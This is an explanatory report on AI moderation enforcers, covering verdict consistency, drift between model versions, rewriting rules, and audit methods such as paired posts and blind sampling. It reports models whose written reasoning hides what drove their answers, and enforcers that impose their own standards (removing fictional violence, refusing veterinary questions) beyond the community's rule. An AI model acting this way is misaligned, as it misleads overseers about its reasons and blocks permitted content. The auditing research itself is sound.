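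A model's answer can also change with how the question is posed. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, wrongly flagged 97% of the acceptable items in one benchmark. When the researchers swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the rate fell to 33%. *Prompting from the bench* put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine phrasings, such as whether the policy covers a loss and whether it does *not*. GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine phrasings in only five disputes, but to at least eight phrasings in 68 disputes. Some phrasings contained double negatives that people also find confusing. The models were mostly small or old, and the later *Speaking of Language* found that newer ones are less affected by how the question is framed.

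If the prompt contains several rules, their order may affect the verdict. The closest evidence is *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), in which models scored stories and summaries on four or six criteria at once. When the researchers changed the order of the criteria, scores depended on a criterion's position in 58 of 60 statistical tests. Those tests don't show that the effect is large, and scoring a story isn't the same as enforcing a rule. A subreddit with eight rules can avoid the problem by checking each rule in a separate request, which takes eight requests per post.

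Even a small share of changed verdicts can matter when violations are rare. Majumdar and colleagues gave models different amounts of Bluesky's policy, from a 242-word list of labels to the full policy. Between 95% and 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same, but the more detailed instructions roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged. This change was an improvement rather than an inconsistency, because the more detailed instructions gave the models new information.

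### Changing the model

Two models can interpret the same rule differently even if each gives the same answer every time. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, pairs of models agreed on 63% to 88% of cases. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had nine frontier models translate ten provisions of European Union law into formal logic, and found systematic differences in the resulting decisions.

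Majumdar and colleagues asked models which parts of Bluesky's policy supported their decisions. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cited similar rules when they agreed on a post. When they disagreed, Gemma often called the post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen called it acceptable and cited an exception. Bluesky could resolve those disagreements by clarifying how the exception applies to the definition. With a five-word rule, both models would have to cite the same words, and it would be hard to tell from their citations why they disagreed.

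Models can also agree with each other where people don't. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The marking regulations didn't specify how many marks an answer should lose for omitting the decisive citation. Two examiners took one view and the third took another, and both views were coherent. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range. If a community's moderators hold the less common view of their own rule, most models may get it wrong in the same way, and comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake.

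Some of the largest measured changes come from new versions of the same model. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Given the same prompt and the same sample of papers, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated 12% worth accepting. When Guo ran each version again, only one paper switched between accept and reject. On a larger random sample of 183 papers, the gap between the versions was 52 percentage points. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 only by rerunning it would have thought its verdicts were very stable.

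The two versions mostly agreed on which papers were better, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of 57 further papers, but they differed on how good a paper had to be to get in. Even after both were told that about 30% of submissions get in, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%. Not every update causes such a jump, since OpenAI's models were harsh in every generation. A rule against low-effort posts, like peer review, depends on an overall judgment of quality, so it would presumably be more prone to this kind of drift than a rule against selling.

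A new version of a model doesn't necessarily match human judgment more closely. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that mark essays, and all five shifted how severely the model marked. Agreement with human markers rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6.

Moderators who run their own bot can delay an update by specifying an exact model version, but the model's behavior may still change. Anthropic says it doesn't change the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude 4.6 model behaved differently in August 2026 than in June under the same identifier. At the low reasoning setting, it reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. By August, it had also started refusing two veterinary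 questions.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between a provider replacing a model and changing how it delivers the same model. In both cases, an earlier test no longer describes the system in use, and nothing in the test result shows that it is out of date. Moderators who use a platform's tool are in an even weaker position, because the platform chooses the model and may not tell them when it changes.

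### Measuring disagreement over a rule

He and colleagues tested two ways to make models interpret rules more consistently: telling the models how to interpret a rule, and rewriting the rule. They used 56 one-line principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." They applied these to 5,000 exchanges from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. A model read one principle, the user's message and the chatbot's response, and decided whether the response complied.

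The panel for the first remedy consisted of five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. He and colleagues measured its disagreement on each case as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of the panel that gives answer $y$. If all five models answer "complies", the entropy is 0 bits. The maximum for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit. A four-to-one split gives about 0.72 bits and a three-to-two split about 0.97, so one dissenter is enough to raise entropy most of the way to its maximum. An average of 0.36 could mean that half the cases split four to one and the other half were unanimous. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer the models give, so a panel that unanimously misreads a rule scores 0.

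Without guidance, the models often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model dissented on more than half of the cases He and colleagues tested. For a principle about recognising a right to universal equality, at least one dissented in 94% of cases. It isn't obvious whether a response about a spreadsheet formula, for example, has to recognise such a right.

### Telling the models how to interpret

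He and colleagues then added one of twelve interpretive instructions to the prompt. One was to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, and another was to follow the principle's purpose. The other ten came from the canons that Scalia and Garner collected for judges. One canon, for example, treats a list as complete, so a forum rule against "memes, polls and screenshots" would allow an animated clip, which the list doesn't mention.

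To save computing time, the researchers tried the instructions only on the five principles that had caused the most disagreement. The table shows the panel's average entropy in bits.

| Principle | No instruction | Follow the words | Follow the purpose | Lowest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (treat lists as complete) |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (give every word some effect) |
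| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (treat lists as complete) |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (follow the purpose, or reconcile all parts) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (reconcile all parts) |

Of the 60 combinations of instruction and principle, 55 reduced the average disagreement. But no instruction worked best for every principle. Following the words produced more agreement than following the purpose on two principles, and less on the other three. A moderation team therefore can't pick an instruction from this table and expect it to make all its rules more consistent. Considerable disagreement remained. Even the lowest figure, 0.40, is what a panel would produce if it split four to one on more than half the cases.

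Instructions can also create disagreement in cases where the models used to agree. He and colleagues calculated how much each instruction reduced entropy in cases where the models had disagreed, then subtracted how much it added in cases where they had agreed. By this stricter measure, only one of the twelve instructions helped with the principle about humanity's benefit.

In cases where instructions to read narrowly and broadly led to opposite answers, all five models leaned towards the broad reading when given neither instruction. The strength of this preference varied, and some principles reversed it. A forum that wants its rules read narrowly therefore has to say so in the prompt.

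### Rewriting the rule until the interpreters agree

For the second remedy, He and colleagues changed the rule itself. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B, each of the twelve instructions in turn, so that it served as twelve interpreters. A smaller model then proposed new wordings for the five principles on which these interpreters disagreed most.

They tried two ways of producing the revisions. In the simpler one, the smaller model saw three difficult cases and proposed ten wordings per round, and the software kept whichever caused the least disagreement. It stopped when a round brought almost no improvement, or after ten rounds. In the other, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with this reward for each revision:

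$$r = 0.8\,(1-\bar{D}) + 0.2\,(1-d)$$

$\bar{D}$ is the average entropy across the difficult cases, and $d$ is the number of characters the revision changes, scaled between 0 and 1. The second term penalizes revisions that stray too far from the original text.

The best revisions nearly eliminated disagreement on the 5,000 test cases, reducing average entropy for the five principles from between 0.27 and 0.41 bits to between 0.02 and 0.10. With the new wordings, one model gave similar results under different instructions. The experiment didn't use the five-model panel, so it doesn't show that different models would agree on the new wordings.

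Some of that agreement came from a change of meaning. One principle originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revision requires them not to "promote or condone" these things. A bread recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so a strict reader could say that it breaks the original, but it plainly satisfies the revision. The revision removes the doubt by dropping the requirement to oppose these things. Seven human annotators rated whether each revision kept the original meaning, and a majority accepted this one, though its average score was only 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1.

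The simpler method strayed much further from the original meaning. It turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a rhyme. For four of the simpler method's five revisions, fewer than half of the annotators were satisfied that the original meaning had survived. A majority accepted all five from the model that the researchers had trained on the whole set of principles. The penalty for changing characters only partly protects a rule's meaning, because inserting "not" adds just four characters, including the space, and can reverse the rule.

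All of this research concerned principles for an AI system's own behaviour, not community rules. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" is far more abstract than "no selling", so it probably leaves more disagreement to remove. The models also judged chatbot responses, not members' posts, and had no earlier decisions or explanations from the people who wrote the principles. A subreddit therefore can't use the effect sizes to predict its own results. The problem with the rewriting applies more generally, because any method that rewards agreement will favour whatever is easiest to agree on.

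The gardening subreddit's rule might become "do not name a political party or candidate", which models would apply almost identically. But this clearer rule would differ from the one the community made. It would allow the quarrels over pesticides that the moderators wanted to stop, and remove a post thanking a candidate who had opened the flower show.

One safeguard is to have moderators approve each revision before it takes effect. If they knowingly accept one that changes the rule's meaning and put it in the sidebar, they have amended their own rule, as they are entitled to do. This prevents software changing the rule without their consent, but only if they notice the change, and the annotators' approval of the torture revision suggests that people can miss one when they compare only the wording. Moderators would do better to look at posts that the old and new versions treat differently,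 such as the pesticide quarrel and the flower-show thank-you.

An approved rewrite may still have been unnecessary. The birdwatchers chose "no excessive posting" because it left them room for judgment, and a wording that gets the same answer from every model would take that away. Moderators who want to keep their discretion can leave the rule vague and have the software send them the posts on which several models, or several runs of the same one, give different answers.

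## How to check that an enforcer applies the rule the community meant

An AI enforcer can give consistent answers and still apply a rule that nobody in the community made. To detect this, someone has to compare its decisions with something the community supplies, such as past decisions or moderators' fresh judgments of a post. Each method misses some kinds of mistakes, so moderators will usually need more than one.

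### Replaying past decisions

Moderators can start by giving the enforcer a few hundred posts they have already dealt with and counting how often its decisions match theirs. The preview in Rules Hub is a small version of this.

Moderators should first measure how often they agree with each other, because their disagreement limits how well any enforcer can score. Suppose two moderators of the knitting forum separately judge 300 old posts and agree on 90% of them. An enforcer that agrees with each of them on 88% is doing about as well as a third moderator might. One that agrees on only 75% is probably misreading the rule or lacks information the moderators had.

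A fair replay uses the rule that was in force when the moderators acted, as Samory and colleagues did with Lemmy's logs. Otherwise, the enforcer loses marks whenever it correctly applies a rule that the moderators have since changed.

Replays reveal large and frequent differences between the enforcer's decisions and the moderators'. They don't reveal violations that moderators overlooked, because the record treats those posts as acceptable. An enforcer can also get a perfect score by copying the moderators' favouritism and prejudices. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), which tests how models moderate images and text together, criticises earlier benchmarks for measuring agreement on outcomes but mostly not testing how models use the rules.

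If moderators adjust a rule's explanation until the replay looks good, the score on those posts will overstate how well the enforcer applies the rule. They should set some posts aside and use them only for the final count.

### Changing the rule and keeping the post

A rule-change test runs the enforcer on the same posts under different versions of a rule. Moderators first choose the posts and write down the verdict each should get under every version. One version might leave the rule out. *SingGuard* (2026) lists subtler edits used to train a moderation model: widening a rule's scope, adding an exemption, or requiring a certain intent. If the gardening subreddit changes "no politics" to "no politics, except local planning decisions", the enforcer should now allow a complaint about the council closing an allotment but still remove a post about a presidential election.

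Some systems fail this test. Llama Guard 4, a moderation model from Meta, classifies every post using its own built-in list of harms unless a developer overrides that step, as Majumdar and colleagues had to do. Adding "name-calling is allowed here" to the prompt might not change its decisions. Its decisions might still match the moderators' fairly often, because many of the posts they remove are offensive by any standard.

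Models that do accept a rule may give it too little weight. According to *SingGuard*, moderation models often learn to link surface features of a post directly to a fixed label, so a new policy in the prompt may not change the verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing models often recognised risky images but didn't reliably follow a changed policy. *LPG* (2026) reports that models left to reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on their safety training. Each paper presents its own improved model, which gives the developers a reason to stress the failings of others, but the agreement among the three is still worrying.

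Developers can also train for this test. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained their model on the same content under contradictory policies, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising which content was bad. They report that it matched or beat much larger models in seven areas, including hate speech and harassment. The lead authors work for Zentropi, the company behind the model. The paper defines fidelity as following the plain meaning of detailed policies that leave little to judgment, which is a different task from working out what two volunteers meant by "excessive".

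The test needs posts whose verdict should stay the same as well as posts whose verdict should change. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether moderation systems can distinguish a slur that members of a group use among themselves, often with pride, from the same word used as an attack. At least five members of the group concerned had labelled each of the study's 300 posts. When the researchers told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs don't violate its policy, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 6 points for attacks, which a test with only reclaimed uses would have missed.

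ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the rise to the model, which had flagged too much, becoming more lenient in general rather than better at distinguishing reclaimed uses from other uses. A tester who looked only at the reclaimed uses would have concluded that the model had learned to apply the exemption. Similarly, Mazzoni and Failla found that giving the model Laya past decisions to consult often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

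If the prompt includes both the rule and past decisions, the tester should vary the two separately, since an enforcer may keep following the past decisions after the rule is removed. Running the enforcer twice with the unchanged rule also helps to show how many verdicts change by chance.

Passing the test shows that the rule affects the enforcer's decisions, but not that the enforcer understands the rule. An enforcer that takes "no politics" to mean only party politics will still pass, because it stops removing election posts when the rule is taken away. The test doesn't show that the enforcer was wrongly leaving up quarrels over pesticides.

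### Pairs of posts that differ in one fact

Moderators can test where an enforcer draws the line by writing two posts that differ only in one fact the moderators care about. On the knitting forum, Dana links to her calculator in both posts, but the calculator is free in one and costs $5 in the other. The moderators would keep the first post and remove the second. An enforcer that keeps both or removes both isn't applying the forum's norm, even though it gets one of them right.

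Other pairs should differ in something irrelevant, such as the member's name or a spelling mistake, and get the same verdict. An enforcer that guessed at random would get both posts right in a quarter of pairs, so one or two successes prove little. A dozen pairs for each important distinction would be more convincing.

Pairs of posts test only the distinctions that moderators think of. Invented posts also tend to be clearer than real ones, so it is better to change one detail of a real post.

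### Judging the reason as well as the verdict

If an enforcer removes a comment that accuses someone of being a paid shill, but does so because the comment contains swearing, it has reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Moderators can catch this by asking the enforcer for its reason and judging that as well as the verdict. They should write down their own verdict and reason before reading the enforcer's, because a fluent explanation may persuade them.

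The reason an enforcer gives for a verdict may not be what produced it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that made an important difference and correctly describes how those factors combined. An explanation can sound plausible without doing either.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers slip a hint about the answer into a question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several, in which language models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example where a misleading hint changed the model's answer but left its reasoning almost the same. On a forum, a well-known member's name might similarly influence the enforcer's decision, even though its explanation discusses only the post.

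*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and *Lie to Me* (2026), reviewing earlier work, describes faithfulness as varying with the task as well as the model. An enforcer may well need written reasoning to count the days between a broadcast and a message, but it hardly needs any to decide whether "you're an idiot" breaks "be civil", so its explanation of that verdict is less likely to show how it reached it.

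In Chance and Chang's study of moderation, the five systems that gave reasons gave very similar ones, even when their verdicts differed. When the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the systems used wording from the definitions to justify both verdicts. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how models justified decisions more than how they made them.

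Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the similarity measure tends to give high scores to any two texts on the same subject. A model can also reasonably use a word from the definition of reclaimed use to explain why a post is derogatory, as in "nothing here expresses pride." The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Still, an explanation that would fit either verdict doesn't help a moderator check which one was right.

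Moderators can test an enforcer's stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. *Position* (2026) describes a similar method, in which researchers alter the factor a model called decisive and check whether its decision changes accordingly. If the enforcer says it removed Dana's reply because the calculator is her own, a moderator can resubmit the reply with the calculator belonging to a stranger. If the enforcer still removes it, something else was responsible. If the enforcer leaves it up, her ownership did matter, though other factors it never mentioned may have mattered too.

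### Blind review of a random sample

None of these checks measures the enforcer's error rate on ordinary posts. To measure it, software has to draw a random sample of members' real posts, including some that the enforcer removed and some that it left alone. The software shuffles them and shows each to a moderator with the surrounding conversation but without the enforcer's verdict. No one compares the two verdicts until the moderator has decided.

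Hiding the verdict matters because people tend to accept an AI's answer when they can see it. Random selection is also important, since posts that reach moderators in other ways, such as through members' reports, aren't typical.

A blind review can measure both wrongful removals and missed violations, but it takes a lot of work, and rare violations may not appear in the sample. Its accuracy also depends on the reviewer's judgment, so a second moderator should judge some of the same posts.

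### Appeals and reversals

Counting appeals and restored posts takes little extra work, but the figures are easy to misread. Suppose an enforcer removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 30 authors appeal and the moderators restore 20 posts, they have granted 67% of the appeals and reversed 2% of the removals, but the enforcer's error rate is 10%.

The other 80 authors may not have known they could appeal, or may have left for another forum. Newcomers are probably less likely to appeal than regulars, so an enforcer that is unfair to newcomers could still have a low reversal rate. Appeals also rarely uncover missed violations, since authors don't appeal when their posts stay up.

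Appeals work better as a warning. If they double in the week after a change of model, someone should investigate. Individual appeals are also useful, because an author who explains why a removal was wrong may describe an exception the moderators never wrote down. A fall in appeals is harder to interpret, since it could mean decisions have improved or members have given up appealing.

### An audit of "No spoilers"

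Suppose a Discord server for fans of a weekly television mystery has the rule "No spoilers". Before testing their AI enforcer, the moderators have to agree on what the rule means. They decide that nobody may reveal what happens in an episode until seven days after it airs, except in that episode's channel, but that guesses are fine. They add this explanation to the enforcer's prompt.

They then write 20 pairs of messages, mostly by editing real ones. In each pair, the enforcer should remove one message and keep the other.

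| Remove | Keep | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "The gardener did it", two days after the episode | The same words, ten days after | Time |
| "The gardener did it", in the general channel | The same words, in the episode's channel | Place |
| "Can't believe it was the gardener" | "I bet it's the gardener" | Knowing or guessing |
| "Bring tissues for Rosa's last scene" | "Bring tissues, I always cry at this show" | Whether it gives away the plot |

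The enforcer judges both messages correctly in 13 of the 20 pairs and removes both in the other seven. In five of those seven, the messages differ only in when they were posted, and the moderators discover that the software gives the enforcer the date of each message but not the date of the broadcast. Rewording the rule wouldn't fix that, so they connect the software to the programme schedule. The other two pairs contain confident guesses ("It's the gardener, calling it now"), and the moderators add one to the explanation as an example of what is allowed. The enforcer then gets all 20 pairs right, along with a few new ones the moderators wrote to check that it hadn't just matched the example.

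The moderators then run the rule-change test on the 20 messages that the enforcer should remove under the original rule. When they replace that rule with "Spoilers are welcome in every channel", the enforcer should keep all 20, but it still removes four. Next, they try "No spoilers for the final episode". Five of the messages give away that episode, and the enforcer removes those five, but it also removes the same four as before.

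All four messages describe a stabbing in some detail. The enforcer seems to be applying its own standard about violence. The server doesn't require that standard, and neither does Discord's policy on private servers, because the stabbing is fictional. This didn't show in the enforcer's ordinary verdicts because the four messages were spoilers anyway. The enforcer would probably also remove a description of the stabbing posted in the episode's channel, where the rule allows it. The moderators add a statement that descriptions of fictional violence are allowed, then run the test again.

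After a month of live use, the enforcer has handled 50,000 messages and removed 2,000. The moderators draw 400 of the removals at random and judge 40 of them wrong, or 10%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.03$$

The true rate is therefore probably between 7% and 13%, or 140 to 260 wrongful removals that month. This range accounts for sampling error but not for the moderators' own mistakes. The moderators also have to judge each message as of the day its author posted it, because most of the episodes are no longer secret by the end of the month.

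This sample contains only messages that the enforcer removed, so checking it won't uncover missed violations, however many removals it includes. An enforcer that removed one blatant spoiler a week and ignored all the others would get a perfect score.

The moderators therefore also draw 400 of the 48,000 messages that the enforcer did not remove, and mix them with the removals before anyone judges them. They find four spoilers, or 1%, which suggests about 480 in the whole month. Because the sample contains so few spoilers, the monthly total could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 130 to 1,200. If about 1,800 of the removals were correct, the enforcer caught between 60% and 93% of all spoilers.

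They could narrow that range by drawing more messages from the two days after each broadcast, when spoilers are most common, then weighting each period's results by its share of the traffic. At 15 seconds a message, one moderator can judge all 800 in three hours and twenty minutes.

### Fixing the meaning with decided cases

After the audit, the moderators have a collection of messages with agreed verdicts, which shows what "No spoilers" means in more detail than the rule itself. Several research teams have gone further and built decided cases into how a community makes or enforces its rules.

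*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) replaces the written rules with precedents. For each new comment, software finds the 15 most similar comments that moderators have already kept or removed. A language model then classifies each of these separately as relevant or not. The new comment gets the most common decision among the relevant precedents. If there is a tie, it gets the decision from the precedent most similar to it.

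Chen and Zhang tested this against moderators' real decisions in three subreddits. With precedents, GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate than when prompted with the community's written rules, by 23.9 percentage points in r/Coronavirus and 32.9 in r/Games. In r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their disputes, the gain was 10.6 points, which could have been due to chance. They suggest that moderators there are unusually tolerant of doubtful posts, which may leave less for precedents to clarify.

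They also had 35 Reddit users do the same task by hand. Letting the chosen precedents decide improved accuracy in r/Coronavirus and r/Games. When participants read the same precedents but decided for themselves, they did no better in those communities than with the written rules. But in r/AmItheAsshole, they did best when they decided for themselves. These results rest on very few comments, just 10 from r/Coronavirus and 20 from r/Games. The team also drew the precedents at random, so some were probably more recent than the comments they helped to decide.

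Precedents make a decision easier to audit. The software counts the votes of similar past cases, so a moderator can read those cases and be sure that they determined the outcome, though it may still be unclear why the model considered them relevant. Nobody can be sure that a model's written explanation determined its decision. However, editing the rules in the sidebar doesn't change how a system based on precedents decides. In *Case as Judge* (2026), which also has similar cases vote, a change of policy takes effect only when somebody relabels the old cases. A community that relaxed its spoiler rule would have to go back through its removals and relabel the ones the new rule allows.

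*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses cases to write the rules. Group members propose a policy and attach concrete cases to it, then vote on whether each case should be allowed, whatever the policy says. If the vote conflicts with the policy, the system suggests editing the policy. This process distinguishes people who disagree about the wording from those who want different outcomes.

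The researchers tried PolicyCraft in two university classes that were writing their own policies on generative AI. They split each class at random between PolicyCraft and a version without the case features. In one discussion, a draft policy let students brainstorm with AI if the ideas were ultimately their own. Someone added a case that the draft would forbid but that they thought should be allowed. Others agreed, and the group revised the policy.

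In the first class, 74% of the policies written with PolicyCraft won clear majority support, compared with 23% in the comparison group. In the second class, the figures were 73% and 37%. These percentages somewhat overstate PolicyCraft's advantage because the comparison groups wrote more policies. In the second class, PolicyCraft produced eight well-supported policies and the simpler version produced seven. Instructors and outside raters found the PolicyCraft policies clearer and more nuanced but less concise, which would matter in a sidebar. No AI enforcer applied any of the policies, so the study shows that cases can help people agree on a rule but doesn't show whether a model will then follow it.

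*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to bots on Discord. Members describe in ordinary language when a bot should act and what it should do. Before they can save a change, the system reruns all their saved cases and generates five new ones, chosen to expose wording that is ambiguous or too narrow, or effects the community wouldn't want. Members mark the bot's responses as good or bad, and by default a change needs three votes to go live. Rerunning old cases is also useful for rules, because a sentence that fixes one mistake can easily cause another.

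In a comparison with 90 people, most found that these cases revealed more problems than ordinary test cases did. Six Discord communities then used Botender for five days. They saved 800 cases, 95% of which the system had generated. Participants said 59% of their edits responded to a specific case. One group grew reluctant to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing it dismiss people's feelings.

The researchers paid the participants and asked each to work on at least one proposal a day, so the heavy use doesn't show what volunteers would do unprompted. Most of the bots answered questions or told jokes. The closest thing to moderation was a bot that responded to angry messages like an old cowboy calming his horse. Botender could only reply to messages, not remove them, and it couldn't see the rest of the conversation. GPT-4.1 both ran the bots and invented the cases, so it may have failed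 to generate the cases it handled worst, and moderators should add some from their own experience.

Jigsaw's prototype gave moderators a more direct way to see how a model interpreted their rule. Abonizio and colleagues describe a tool with one field for past posts and another for the community's rules. Nine moderators attended a workshop where participants could edit a rule and watch the system's response change. Many had been wary of AI, and being able to adjust and test it made them less wary. But the researchers report no accuracy figures, and growing trust doesn't show that the verdicts were right. Someone who edits a rule until the system judges the posts on the screen correctly may also end up with a rule that fits only those posts.

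Early tests of the finished tool raised concerns about misuse, so Jigsaw gave it to professional safety teams instead of volunteer moderators. That may have been prudent, but it meant that the moderators, who are best placed to notice when a model has misread their rule, couldn't use the tool.

### Who can run each check

Different people can run each check, depending on what the platform lets them see and do.

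| Check | Who can run it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past decisions | Moderators, the platform, and outside researchers if the records are public | Old posts, the decisions on them, and the rule as it then stood |
| Rule-change test | Moderators and the platform | A way to run test posts under an edited rule without affecting real ones |
| Paired posts | Moderators, the platform, and members who can check a draft | A way to submit test posts and see the verdicts |
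| Review of reasons | Moderators, and members for their own posts | The stated reason, the rule applied and the surrounding conversation |
| Blind sample | Moderators, or researchers with moderators as judges | A random draw of removed and untouched posts |
| Appeals and reversals | Moderators and the platform | Records of removals, appeals and outcomes, with dates |

The platform can run almost all of these checks, but it doesn't know what each community means by its rules. For instance, its staff could draw the random sample for "No spoilers", but only people from the server can say whether a confident guess counts as a spoiler. The platform also has an interest in publishing whichever figure looks best. It therefore makes sense for the platform to supply the data and testing tools and for moderators to judge the cases.

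Members have the least access, since they can't see most removed posts and may not be able to read the instructions for applying their own rules. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, warn that moderators may keep their prompts secret for fear that people will use them to evade the rules. Moderators may not see all the instructions either, because the model's developer and the platform can add ones that take priority over theirs. Neumann and colleagues want tests of how sensitive decisions are to the prompt, meaningful disclosure to members, and a right to contest decisions. Where members can have an AI check a draft before posting, as Reddit has tested, they could also compare its results for pairs of drafts without disrupting the forum.

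Every result also needs a record of the model version, the rule and the full prompt behind it. Platforms should announce any change to the model or to their part of the prompt. If they don't, moderators can rerun the same 40 test messages every week and do a new audit if the verdicts suddenly change.

Outside researchers depend on public records. Anyone can retrieve Lemmy's moderation log through a free interface. Reddit's API restrictions prevented Samory and colleagues from retrieving all the rules they needed or restoring the full text of rules that an older dataset had cut short. Full public logs can expose the targets of abusive comments to the abuse again and make the people who wrote the comments targets of harassment. A platform could reduce those risks by giving vetted researchers private access to the posts and publishing only the error rates.
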